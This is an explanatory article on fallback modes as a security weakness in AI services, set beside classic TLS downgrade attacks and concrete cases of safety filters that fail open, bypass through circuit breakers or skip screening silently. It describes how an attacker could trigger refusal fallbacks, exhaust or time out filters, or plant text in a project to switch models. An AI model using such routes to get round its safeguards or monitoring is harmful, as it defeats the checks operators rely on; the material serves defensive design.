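# Fallback modes as an attack surface in AI safety systems

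## What is a fallback mode, and why would an attacker want one?

A fallback mode is the state a system enters when its normal mode fails, runs out of capacity or is blocked by a rule. For example, a phone that loses its fast network switches to a slower one. AI services fall back in many ways: a smaller model answers because the usual one is busy, the software skips a safety check that has timed out, a request that one model declined goes to another, or a person approves an action that an automatic reviewer could not judge. This is usually sensible engineering, because the user gets something better than an error message.

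A fallback mode is useful to an attacker when it is less secure than the normal mode. *CWE-636*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the nonprofit MITRE, covers products designed to respond to an error by switching to a less secure state than necessary, for instance by choosing the weakest encryption available. The product then has all the weaknesses of that state. MITRE attributes this design to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep things running and support costs low. Its example is a network switch, a device that uses a lookup table to send each message only to the machine that should receive it. If an attacker floods the table until it overflows, the switch may revert to sending every message to every machine, including the attacker's, who can then eavesdrop without having cracked a password or broken any encryption.

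### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an AI coding assistant why a login page keeps failing. Up to six components handle her request, though their arrangement varies from service to service.

A router first decides which of several models answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, with "mini" versions taking over once a user reached a usage limit. Routing can also serve safety. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025, the company had been routing conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models. If a router breaks, the obvious substitute is a single default model for everyone, which ends any such sorting.

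A safety filter, which vendors often call a guardrail, is a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) that screens prompts or answers and can block them. Like any other model, it needs computing capacity and can time out. The software around it can then stop the request, let it through unchecked, or use a check that needs less computing. For that lighter check, the tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* suggests simple pattern matching, stored verdicts for prompts seen before, or a smaller classifier.

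A system can also fall back to a different model. The primary model is the one the developer asked for, and a fallback model answers when the primary does not. In Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, a user can list up to three fallback models. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that the program tries them in order when the primary is overloaded or unavailable, and returns to the primary at the next message. The fallback may be a legacy model, an older one that the provider keeps in service after a newer one has replaced it.

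A second filter screens the answer. It has the same options on failure as the first, but many services display an answer as the model produces it, so the user may have read half of it before the filter finishes checking it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when a classifier stops an answer midway and the developer has turned on a fallback. If the answer is being streamed, the fallback model continues from the partial text. If the service delivers answers whole, it discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

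A coding assistant also acts, by running commands and changing files, and so a fifth component, the tool reviewer, checks those actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a surprisingly deep stack of substitutes for this one step:

- If Anthropic's server does not review a session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier.
- If the usual classifier model is unavailable, the reviewing job normally falls to the same model that is doing the work.
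- If the server returns no verdict on an action, the action does not run.
- After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person at the keyboard. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the assistant keeps working.

The last component is the log, along with any monitoring that reads it. OpenAI monitors all tool-using traffic in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour. A log can fail while the rest of the system keeps running, with nothing to replace it. According to tianpan.co, a skipped filter may leave only a line in a debugging file, which engineers find after the incident. A fallback is called silent if it is neither visible to the user nor recorded in the logs.

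### What sets a fallback off

Some fallbacks follow an error or a timeout, when a component crashes, returns unreadable output, or takes too long. Others follow overload, when the component works but demand exceeds its capacity. Usage limits belong with overload because volume triggers them, even though someone chose the number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a limit of 160 messages every three hours for subscribers on two paid plans, after which chats switch to the mini version until the limit resets.

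The remaining trigger is a deliberate decision. A rule excludes the normal mode even though nothing has broken, typically because a filter has flagged the prompt. Sending the declined request to another model is called a refusal fallback.

Software differs in how strictly it separates these cases. In Anthropic's programming interface, only a classifier's decline triggers the refusal fallback, and the developer receives overload and server errors directly. LiteLLM is a gateway through which companies reach models from several vendors. Its *Fallback Management Endpoints* lists a general fallback for any error, another for inputs too long for the primary model, and a third for requests that the primary's safety filters reject, which go to a model "with different content policies". The triggers can also interact. If Anthropic's fallback model is overloaded when a declined request reaches it,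 the developer gets the original refusal, so heavy load makes the service stricter in that design.

A useful security question is who can trigger a fallback. Anyone who can submit a prompt can write one that a filter will flag, and anyone with an account can use up an allowance. Making a component crash or time out usually takes more traffic or skill, but an attacker can also wait for an ordinary outage.

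### Two meanings of "weaker"

A fallback can be weaker because the model is less capable or because fewer checks surround it. In practice, either weakness can occur without the other, though people conflate them.

Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is one of the two most capable models in Claude Code. When its classifiers flag a biology request, Anthropic has the program rerun the request on Opus 5, a less capable model. Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers and no further fallback, so if they also flag the request, it is refused. An attacker who triggered the switch on purpose would therefore reach a less capable model that is still filtered.

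Some requests that Fable's classifiers block must get an answer from Opus 5, or there would be no point in running them again. Anthropic's stated policy is to set safeguards for each model and subject according to the model's capability, presumably because it thinks a less capable model can safely answer more. On that view, a fallback model is "less guarded" only if its safeguards are weaker relative to what it can do, and counting blocked prompts is not enough to determine that.

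OpenAI's fallback for its GPT-5.6 models gave up a little capability and a little protection. Some cybersecurity and biology requests went through an additional automated check, and users who were offered the option could retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that did not use that check. OpenAI says its other safeguards still apply to the retry.

A stronger model doesn't always come with stronger protection, either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* notes that Fable 5 includes safety classifiers and Mythos 5 does not. An attacker seeking dangerous help needs a model capable enough to give it and checks loose enough to allow it, so a fallback to a much less capable model is of little use even with no filter. The greater concern is a fallback model that is nearly as capable as the primary but lacks one of its checks.

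### Failing open and failing closed

When a check cannot run, a system that fails open lets the request through, and one that fails closed blocks it. MITRE uses "failing open" more broadly, for any drop into a less secure state.

Every filter in service fails either open or closed, and tianpan.co points out that the policy is often an accident of error-handling code. A filter fails open if its error routine notes the error and carries on, and fails closed if the routine turns every error into a refusal. One product can do both. Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode fail closed on single actions, which do not run without a verdict from the classifier. But if the classifier is unavailable to review the final report of a subagent (a helper that the main assistant starts for part of a job), the mode fails open and passes the report through with a note to verify the work. Failing open removes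 protection, while failing closed can take a working service down along with the filter.

"Fail open" and "fail closed" can mean opposite things in different fields. In an electrical circuit, "open" means broken, so an open circuit carries no current and a closed one does. The settings on some network equipment are named in this electrical sense. Nokia's *Bypass modes*, a page from a manual for its network equipment, describes what happens when the module that inspects traffic is lost. By default, the system forwards the traffic without inspection, which Nokia calls "fail to closed". The optional "fail to open" setting drops the traffic. Both terms mean the reverse of what they mean in computer security, so an engineer who relied on the computer security meaning to choose a setting would get the opposite of what she intended.

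The term "fail safe" is also ambiguous. MITRE uses "failing safe" for the secure choice, but Slade (2006), in *Dictionary of Information Security*, records that security people sometimes take "fail safe" to mean a tendency to fail open, which lets access continue even for those who should not have it. It is safer to describe what happens to the request.

### Who the attackers are

The most obvious attacker is a user who wants help that the service forbids. This person controls the prompt, sees each refusal and can try again. Providers plan for this. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, "to disrupt attempts to circumvent" its safeguards at scale. The charge covers three subjects, including biology, in which the company measures few false positives (harmless requests that a filter flags as harmful). It excludes cybersecurity, where it would presumably fall on more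 innocent users. After many risky-looking requests from one account, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional check on everything the user sends to certain models, whatever the subject.

A third party can attack without an account by planting text where the model will read it, which security researchers call prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Codex system card*, websites, documentation and search results can all carry malicious instructions, and a successful injection could leak a user's code, add a backdoor or delete files. If the system has a fallback, planted text could also switch the user to a different model. Claude Code sends background material from a developer's project along with the first message, and Anthropic warns that security or biology material in the project can trip the classifier on its own. A developer who asks about a login page may then get an answer from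 a different model. Anthropic's documentation describes this as a nuisance for people with legitimate projects and reports no attacks that use it, but an outsider who can add a file to the project could trigger the switch deliberately.

The tool reviewer has some protection from planted text. Anthropic removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the review requests that Claude Code itself sends, so hostile text in those results cannot reach the classifier directly.

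An attacker can also trigger a fallback by overloading or breaking a component. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for writers of internet standards, describes denial-of-service attacks as ones that use up a machine's resources or crash it, so that legitimate users cannot get in. When a system has a fallback, the outage can be a means to something else, such as getting past a filter that fails open. Filters are a tempting target because, according to tianpan.co, operators tend to give them only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so they run out first when traffic surges. If the filter fails closed, the same flood shuts down the service, which may suit a different attacker.

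### The difference from network security

A downgrade attack makes a system use a weaker mode when it supports a stronger one and would otherwise have chosen it. The term comes from network security, where the classic cases involve encrypted connections and the attacker usually sits between two honest parties. Rescorla and Korver describe the usual assumption that the computers at both ends are sound, while the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, delete, alter and forge messages. A browser and a bank's server both stand to lose from a weak connection, so designers can have each end help the other detect interference.

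In an AI service, the attacker may be the user whose requests the filter is meant to stop. A user who has just obtained a forbidden answer from a less guarded model has no reason to report it. A defence that relies on the user's software to insist on the strong mode does nothing against such a user, so the provider has to enforce the choice of mode itself.

The contrast is a matter of degree. *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2021) proposed that internet engineers also plan for endpoints that are malicious or whose interests differ from those of users. Planted text, in turn, resembles the older model, because the developer and the provider at either end are honest and an outsider's text enters between them.

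## How did attackers force secure connections into weaker modes?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. It grew out of the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), and the versions in order are SSL 2.0 and 3.0, then TLS 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the last of which came out in 2018. Because browsers and servers of different ages have to work together, most of them support several versions and many combinations of algorithms. When researchers break one algorithm, operators can switch it off and keep using the others. But this flexibility also keeps weak modes available long after better ones exist, and an attacker who controls the network between the browser and the server only has to get them to choose a weak one.

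### How two computers agree on a connection

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. In versions up to 1.2, it goes roughly like this when the two sides create their keys by the Diffie-Hellman method:

1. The browser sends a hello message with the highest version it supports, a fresh random number, and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named bundle of algorithms for exchanging keys, encrypting data and detecting changes to it.
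2. The server replies with the version and cipher suite it has chosen, and a random number of its own.
3. The server sends a certificate, which ties its name to a public key, and its half of the key exchange: a large prime p, a number g, and the value gᵇ mod p, where b is secret. It signs the two random numbers and these parameters.
4. The browser picks its own secret a and sends gᵃ mod p. Both sides can now compute gᵃᵇ mod p and derive their keys from it. An eavesdropper would have to recover a or b (a calculation known as a discrete logarithm), which takes far too long if p is large enough.
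5. Each side sends a "finished" message containing a message authentication code, or MAC, computed over its own record of the handshake. A MAC is a checksum that only someone with the key can produce. If anyone altered a message on the way, the two records differ and the connection fails.

A browser and server share no key when they exchange their first messages, so those messages travel unprotected. SSL 2.0 didn't check afterwards whether anyone had altered them. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) describes how an attacker could edit the list of cipher suites so that only the weakest remained. SSL 3.0 added a check in its finished messages, but many servers still accepted SSL 2.0. An attacker could change the version number in the browser's hello message from 3.0 to 2.0, and the connection would run without the check.

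### POODLE: forcing a retry with an older version

Some old servers handled version numbers badly. A server that knows only TLS 1.0 should answer a TLS 1.2 hello by choosing 1.0, but faulty ones broke off the handshake. Browser makers worked around this by having the browser try again with an older version whenever a handshake failed. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, called this workaround the "downgrade dance" and showed how to exploit it:

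1. The browser offers TLS 1.2, and the attacker blocks the handshake. To the browser, this looks the same as a faulty server or a bad connection.
2. The browser retries with TLS 1.1 and then TLS 1.0. The attacker blocks those attempts too.
3. The browser offers SSL 3.0, and the attacker lets the message through.
4. The server would have accepted TLS 1.2, but it receives a hello that gives SSL 3.0 as the browser's highest version, so it agrees to that.

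The finished messages don't detect this, because nobody altered the handshake that succeeded. Both sides have the same record of an ordinary SSL 3.0 connection, and neither record includes the failed attempts.

The attacker then exploits a weakness in SSL 3.0, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks and fills up the last one with padding. Its message authentication code (MAC) does not cover the padding, so a server cannot fully check whether someone has changed it. The attacker gets a script running in the victim's browser, for example through a web page the victim visits. The script makes the browser send repeated requests to the target site, each carrying the victim's login cookie, while the attacker alters the encrypted data in transit. The server rejects most altered requests but accepts about one in 256, and each acceptance reveals one byte of the cookie. A 16-byte cookie would therefore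 take about 4,000 requests.

SSL 3.0's only other kind of encryption, the RC4 cipher, leaks information when it encrypts the same secret many times. Möller and colleagues concluded that SSL 3.0 had no secure cipher suite left. The protocol dated from 1996, and its flaws would have mattered little to people using up-to-date browsers on up-to-date sites if the retry hadn't let attackers force connections back to it.

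### Logjam: reviving export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, US law restricted the export of strong cryptography. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 therefore included deliberately weak "export-grade" cipher suites, which for Diffie-Hellman meant primes of at most 512 bits. Many servers kept supporting these suites after the rules lapsed. In March 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned 539,000 encrypted sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4% still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman (*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019).

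Modern browsers never offered export-grade Diffie-Hellman, so in the Logjam attack, the attacker rewrites the browser's hello message to offer only that suite. The server selects it and sends a signed 512-bit prime. The attacker then changes the suite named in the server's reply to ordinary Diffie-Hellman and forwards the signed prime unchanged. The signature remains valid because it covers the random numbers and key-exchange parameters but not the name of the cipher suite. The export-grade message also has the same format as the ordinary one, and browsers at that time accepted 512-bit primes.

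The browser and server now have different records of the handshake, which the finished messages would normally reveal. But the key for those messages comes from the exchange the attacker has just weakened. If the attacker can recover the server's secret b before the browser times out, he can compute the keys, forge the finished message, and read or change everything that follows.

For that, the attacker needs to compute a discrete logarithm quickly. Server operators had made this easier by sharing primes, because most of the computation depends only on the prime, and 92.3% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of just two. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week of computation on each prime, after which they could break a single connection in a median of 70 seconds. Browsers usually time out sooner, but the team could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely, and some servers reused the same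 b for hours, which gave an attacker time to prepare. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the week-long computation to about two days.

Based on the scan, an attacker who could break every 512-bit group could have read typical connections to 118 of the popular sites by eavesdropping alone, and to 45,100 by also forcing downgrades.

A closely related attack called FREAK did the same to another key-exchange method, RSA, but relied on a bug in the client's software. Logjam worked even against software that followed the specification. Browser makers responded by refusing small primes, and Google removed this form of Diffie-Hellman from Chrome.

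### Email: removing the encryption altogether

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which had no encryption when it appeared in the early 1980s. A 2002 extension added optional encryption. The receiving server lists STARTTLS among its features, the sending server replies with the STARTTLS command, and a TLS handshake follows. If any of these steps fails, the sending server normally delivers the message unencrypted. The system fails open so that encryption can spread gradually, since a server that insisted on TLS could not deliver mail to the many servers that had not yet adopted it.

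An attacker on the path can therefore prevent encryption without breaking a cipher. If the attacker garbles the STARTTLS command or deletes STARTTLS from the list of features, the sending server treats the receiving server as unable to encrypt.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, looked for signs of this across the public internet in April 2015. Mail servers often quote back a command they do not recognise, so the team sent STARTTLS and examined the replies. The command came back altered from 5,756 servers, nearly always as a row of Xs. Another 35,649 showed the corruption in their feature lists, for a total of 41,405. Only 14% of the servers that failed to set up encryption quoted the command, so the true number was probably higher.

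These servers carried a small fraction of the world's mail, but the effect varied widely by country. Over one week that April, 96% of messages sent from Tunisia to Gmail lost their encryption this way, and the share exceeded 20% in seven countries.

Some of this may not have been an attack in the usual sense. The row of Xs matches an advertised feature of certain Cisco firewalls, which disable encryption to inspect mail for malformed addresses and malicious commands. Durumeric and colleagues stress that such devices are not inherently malicious and that administrators may not know how they affect security. The 423 networks where every mail server was affected included those of companies, banks, universities, hospitals and a provider of in-flight internet access. The messages then crossed the internet in readable form, and neither sender nor recipient was warned.

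### Certificate checks that browsers skipped

Most browsers also failed open when checking for revoked certificates. An authority may revoke a certificate it has issued, for instance because someone has stolen the matching private key. For years, browsers checked for this by querying the authority's server while connecting to a site. If the server didn't answer, most browsers connected anyway, because these servers were often slow or unreachable and refusing to connect would have locked users out of legitimate sites.

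In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google Chrome engineer, argued that a revocation check is close to worthless if the browser connects anyway when it gets no answer. An attacker generally has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen key, and an attacker who can do that can also block the query to the certificate authority. The check therefore fails during an attack. An AI service's safety filter would have the same weakness if an attacker could make it time out at will and the service then continued without it. Langley's argument is weaker for an attacker near the website, who may not control the path between the user and the certificate authority.

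Browsers now download revocation data before they connect. Chrome downloads a list of selected revocations. In 2025 Mozilla began giving Firefox a compressed record of nearly all revocations, so the browser can look up a certificate on the user's own machine. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of certificates, shut down its revocation query service in August 2025. Certificates also expire sooner. Since March 2026, new ones have lasted at most 200 days, and the limit is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. An attacker can still block the downloads, but must keep blocking them until the stored list is out of date.

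### Sorting the attacks

Alashwali and Rasmussen looked for what these attacks have in common. They took fifteen published cases, from SSL 2.0 to a draft of TLS 1.3, and classified each by four features:

- **Element** is what the attacker downgrades: an algorithm, the protocol version, or the whole TLS layer, as in email.
- **Vulnerability** is where the flaw lies. It may be in an implementation, in the protocol's design, or in the trust model, meaning the arrangement of keys and parties around the protocol.
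- **Method** is what the attacker does to the messages: modify them, drop them, or inject new ones.
- **Damage** is broken security if the attacker defeats secrecy, authentication or integrity outright, and weakened security if the two sides merely end up with a less preferred mode that nobody has broken yet.

The table sorts seven of the fifteen attacks, following the paper's descriptions of them.

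| Attack | Element | Vulnerability | Method | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | Version | Implementation | Dropping | Broken |
| Logjam | Algorithm | Design | Modification | Broken |
| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation | Modification | Broken |
| DROWN | Algorithm | Trust model | Modification | Broken |
| STARTTLS stripping | Layer | Design | Modification | Broken |
| Forward secrecy rollback | Algorithm | Implementation | Dropping | Weakened |
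| Retry attack on draft TLS 1.3 | Algorithm | Design | Injection | Weakened |

DROWN shows why the trust model needs its own category. A server can have a strong key and a modern protocol and still be vulnerable if its operator uses the same key on a second machine that runs SSL 2.0, because an attacker can use the second machine to decrypt secrets meant for the first. The forward secrecy rollback leaves the connection secure today, but anyone who records it and later obtains the server's long-term key can read it.

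Thirteen of the fifteen attacks are classified as broken security. That number overstates how dangerous a typical downgrade is, partly because researchers publish the attacks that work best. Seven of the cases were also theoretical, and for those Alashwali and Rasmussen mostly assumed the worst outcome. It is also debatable whether the email flaw lies in SMTP's design, as they classify it. The standard doesn't require encryption, but an operator could still choose to require it.

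### A definition of downgrade security

*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) defines resistance to downgrade attacks precisely enough to support proofs. Each side starts with a configuration, cfg, which lists the versions, algorithms and keys it accepts and its preferences among them. The handshake ends in a mode, the combination that the two sides use. A function, Nego, takes the two configurations and returns the mode the sides would reach without an attacker.

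Let π be the client's session and π′ the server's session that belongs to it. (In TLS, the two share the same pair of random numbers.) The client's session is downgraded if it completes and

π.mode ≠ Nego(π.cfg, π′.cfg).

A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of making the two sides use a different mode from the one their configurations would otherwise have produced.

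Under the definition, two machines that use SSL 3.0 because it is the best mode they share have not been downgraded. An attacker who stops the connection completely has not downgraded it either, since a session has to complete before it can count as downgraded. POODLE is harder to classify. The attacker blocks several sessions, and the browser then starts a new one whose configuration goes no higher than SSL 3.0. Taken literally, the definition does not count that last session as downgraded, because it uses the best mode its configuration allows. The attack counts as a downgrade only if one treats the whole series of attempts as a single negotiation.

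No protocol can protect every pair of configurations, so the definition applies only to pairs that satisfy a stated condition, written DP for "downgrade protection". According to Bhargavan and colleagues, if both sides enable an entirely insecure mode, no sound cryptographic method can stop an attacker from pushing them into it. The condition's requirements vary a good deal between protocols. In SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, a client or server that demands signatures from the other side is protected by its own settings if it accepts only strong signature algorithms and the keys are genuine. A TLS 1.2 client also depends on the server having no weak Diffie-Hellman groups, and it cannot inspect the server's configuration to check this.

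Bhargavan and colleagues proved that in a downgrade-secure protocol, a weak mode that two parties would never choose for themselves does not endanger authentication between them. An operator can therefore keep an old mode for old equipment without exposing everyone else. The team also proved that SSH version 2 with public-key login is downgrade-secure, and confirmed that TLS up to version 1.2 generally is not.

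### Repair 1: authenticate the whole handshake

The finished messages were the original fix for downgrade attacks, but they do not detect POODLE, and a Logjam attacker can forge them. Another attack, SLOTH, exploits weaknesses in MD5 and SHA-1, the hash functions that TLS 1.0 and 1.1 use to condense the record of the handshake before authenticating it. An attacker can, at least in theory, construct two different handshakes with the same hash.

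TLS 1.3 deals with the Logjam problem by having the server sign the full record of the handshake, including both hello messages, with its long-term key. An attacker who breaks a weak key exchange can no longer hide the tampering, because the signature doesn't depend on that exchange. This protection was incomplete in draft 10 of the standard, which restarted the running hash of the handshake whenever a server asked the client to try a different Diffie-Hellman group. Bhargavan and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could inject such a request and move the two sides to a less preferred group. Draft 11 carried the hash across retries.

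The new signature protects only connections that use TLS 1.3. If an attacker can move a connection to TLS 1.2, the old weaknesses return.

### Repair 2: announce that this is a retry

POODLE works because the server cannot distinguish a retry from a first attempt by an old browser. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015), published as RFC 7507, standardised a way to mark retries. When a browser retries with an older version, it adds a special value to its list of cipher suites. The value does not represent a real suite, so a server can never select it. A server that recognises the value compares the version in the browser's hello message with the highest version it supports. If the server supports a higher version, something disrupted the earlier attempt, and the server ends the connection with an "inappropriate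 fallback" alert. Otherwise, the server supports nothing newer, and the handshake continues.

The signal is sent in the list of cipher suites, so servers that don't recognize it ignore it, and it helps only once both the browser and the server have been updated. The alert does not prove an attack, since an ordinary network fault can also cause a retry. Moeller and Langley advise browsers that retry after network faults to return to their highest version when they receive the alert.

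The standard recommends the signal but doesn't require it. Moeller and Langley accept that a browser maker introducing a new protocol version might omit the signal when retrying with the next lower version, so that users can still connect while engineers fix early problems. They warn that omitting it makes downgrade attacks possible, and they strongly recommend it for any retry with SSL 3.0. If operators of large sites updated some machines in a group before others, an updated machine might reject a retry that a browser needed to reach an old one. The safe order was to install the new software everywhere with the new protocol version switched off, then switch it on once no old machines remained.

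The signal also relies on the older protocol to protect the hello message that carries it. Bhargavan and colleagues noted that even if both ends implemented the signal, an attacker could block TLS 1.3, let the browser fall back to TLS 1.2, and then break the connection with a known attack on TLS 1.2.

### Repair 3: mark the server's random number

A better place for a warning is one the attacker cannot edit even after weakening the key exchange. Logjam exploited what the server's signature left out, but that signature does cover the server's random number. Bhargavan and colleagues therefore proposed that a server always write its highest supported version into that number, even when it uses an older one. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 but is offered TLS 1.2 can then check the number to see whether the server supports a newer version.

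*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018), the final standard, marks downgrades with a fixed pattern. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates an older version, it sets the last eight bytes of its random number to this pattern. The first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD", according to a message on the mailing list of the widely used download tool curl (2021), and the eighth shows whether the server chose TLS 1.2 or an earlier version. A client that offered TLS 1.3 should abort if it finds the pattern. Older clients treat the bytes as random and continue as before.

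The marker protects a connection only if the server signs its random number. TLS 1.2 also allows an older form of RSA key exchange without that signature, so an attacker who breaks the exchange can change the number unnoticed. Programmers can also forget to include the marker, because a server without it works normally until someone attacks. A Mozilla bug report describes an automated test in which a server omitted the marker when negotiating TLS 1.0 and 1.1, contrary to the standard.

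### Repair 4: remove the old versions

An attacker cannot force a connection into a mode that either side refuses to use. Möller and colleagues noted that disabling SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server alone was enough to stop POODLE completely.

Removing a weak mode breaks compatibility with systems that depend on it, and some operators put it off for years. Bhargavan and colleagues reported in 2016 that 10% of web servers still supported SSL 2.0, and that about a quarter still supported export-grade suites, which had been obsolete since 2000. Removal can also reduce security if the next fallback is even weaker. In October 2014, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail fell from 73% to 50%, reaching its low on the day POODLE became public. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that administrators misconfigured their mail servers while trying to disable SSL 3.0. Because email is sent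 unencrypted when a secure connection fails, this mistake would have left the affected messages without any encryption.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standards, formally retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2021 with RFC 8996, which also made the fallback signal of RFC 7507 obsolete. TLS 1.2 was now the oldest version anyone was supposed to use, and the marker already protected against downgrades to it from TLS 1.3.

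The IETF has since begun to phase out TLS 1.2 as well. In July, RFC 9846, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (IETF, 2026), replaced the 2018 text and made the TLS 1.2 specification obsolete, though existing systems can still run TLS 1.2. The same month, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) established the rule in its title, but exempted DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that may lose or reorder messages, because DTLS 1.3 is not yet widely available.

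## What happens when a safety filter is down, slow or missing?

Every safety filter stops working at some point, and the software around it then has to do something with the request. An operator therefore can't remove the fallback entirely, as they can by switching off an old version of TLS.

### How software comes to skip a filter

Many filters run as a separate service that the application calls over a network. The call can fail in several ordinary ways:

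- The filter takes longer than the application is willing to wait, and the call times out.
- The call ends in an error, such as a dropped connection or an unreadable reply, and the application logs the error and carries on.
- The application has used up its quota with the filter's provider, or its access key has expired, so the provider rejects every call.
- After several failures in a row, a component called a circuit breaker stops calling the filter for a while.

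A few lines of pseudocode illustrate tianpan.co's point that error handling often settles the policy by accident.

```
function screen(prompt):
    try:
        verdict = ask_filter(prompt, wait at most 2 seconds)
        if verdict is "harmful":
            return BLOCK
    on any error:
        write_to_log("filter error")
    return ALLOW
```

The last line is meant for prompts that the filter has found harmless. But after a timeout, the program writes its log entry and reaches the same line, so the filter fails open. The programmer may only have wanted to stop a small fault from crashing the application. Without error handling, the timeout would have ended the request and the filter would have failed closed, again without anyone choosing that.

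The security company NeuralTrust publishes code for its TrustGuard filter that makes the choice explicit. One function handles every failure, meaning any exception or any reply whose status code isn't 200 (success). If the operator has chosen to fail open, the function logs a warning that the traffic wasn't inspected and returns "allow". Otherwise it stops the request with status code 503 (service unavailable). It treats a brief timeout the same way as a rejected key or a spent quota, which web services usually report with codes 401 and 429. If the filter fails open, a timeout lets one request through, while a rejected key lets every request through until somebody replaces the key.

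The LiteLLM gateway can use Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks, to check requests. According to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, the gateway blocks a request by default if the scanner doesn't respond within ten seconds. An operator can set it to allow requests while the scanner is unavailable, but configuration errors still block them.

Circuit breakers protect a program from a failing service by no longer calling it, so that requests don't pile up waiting for an answer. cdot65's *Circuit Breaker*, a developer's documentation for software that also uses Prisma AIRS, describes how one works with a safety filter:

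1. In normal operation the breaker is "closed". Every request goes to the scanner, and the breaker counts consecutive failures.
2. After five failures in a row it "opens". For the next 60 seconds it doesn't contact the scanner, and returns an artificial "allow" result for every prompt and response.
3. The first request after that serves as a test. If the scanner answers, normal scanning resumes. If it doesn't, the bypass continues.

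When this breaker opens, requests still reach the model but aren't scanned, whereas an open breaker in most services makes requests fail quickly. Even if the scanner recovered after two seconds, traffic would stay unscanned until the minute was up. Someone who could cause five consecutive failures would also get a minute of unscanned traffic, whether or not the scanner was still failing. Operators can change the failure threshold and the one-minute period, and cdot65 warns that a threshold of two or three failures may bypass scanning during a brief fault.

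### Azure: an unfiltered answer that looks like a success

Microsoft's Azure cloud runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If this system is down or cannot finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as it stood in April 2026.

An unfiltered answer looks much like one that passed the filter. A flagged prompt produces the error status code 400, and a flagged answer comes with code 200 and the finish reason "content_filter". An unfiltered answer also comes with code 200, but with an ordinary finish reason, such as having reached the length limit. Its content_filter_results field contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that checks only the status code and the finish reason will treat the answer as one that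 passed.

Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object. A developer who finds it can withhold the unfiltered answer, so the filter in effect fails closed for the application's users even though it fails open at Microsoft's end. This protects users from answers they didn't want, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants the forbidden answer himself. Microsoft's abuse monitoring, which is separate from the filter, might catch him later. Microsoft gives no figure for how often answers go out unfiltered.

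### Model Armor: no filter in the region

Google Cloud's Model Armor filter screens, among other things, calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server is on the tool's side of the connection and might, for example, let an assistant search a user's email.

Google doesn't offer Model Armor in every jurisdiction. As of September 2026, where it is missing, most of Google's MCP servers send requests to Model Armor in another jurisdiction. That ensures screening but may break a customer's rules about where its data can be processed. Some servers instead keep requests within the jurisdiction, either to respect such rules or for reliability. If Model Armor is missing there, they skip the screening, and "No errors or logs are written".

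Of the 55 products that Google Cloud lists, only Unified Maintenance may skip screening when a customer has enabled Model Armor. The other 54 always call Model Armor, although the entry for Audit Manager carries an exception. A server can keep requests local and still screen them all if Google offers that server only in places that have Model Armor.

Azure's gap is broader because it can affect any filtered model during an outage, but it ends with the outage and leaves a trace. Google's gap is confined to one product, but it can occur without an outage or other failure and lasts as long as the region lacks the service. A customer who had enabled Model Armor and checked the logs would see no sign of a problem.

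### Gateways and plugins

Companies often attach filters to a gateway such as LiteLLM, and many of these filters fail closed by default. Penserai, which documents one such gateway, reasons that an operator who turns on a content check will assume that an action doesn't go ahead if the check didn't run. The filter described in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* and the plugin in cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* have the same default. All of them let the operator switch to failing open.

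Mend, another security company, made the opposite choice for its filtering library. If a check fails to run, the library does not treat this as a safety violation and lets the request continue. A developer can look for the failure in the results or turn on a strict setting that raises an error.

A single product can fail closed in one case and open in another. Fiddler, which sells monitoring and filtering for AI systems, has a LiteLLM connection that by default fails closed if Fiddler's service is unreachable but open if a detector inside the service times out or crashes. Each case has its own setting, so an operator who read about only the first would wrongly conclude that the filter always fails closed. Fiddler's example configuration sets both to fail closed.

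Fiddler warns that versions of LiteLLM before 1.91.0 accept its failure settings but silently ignore some of them.

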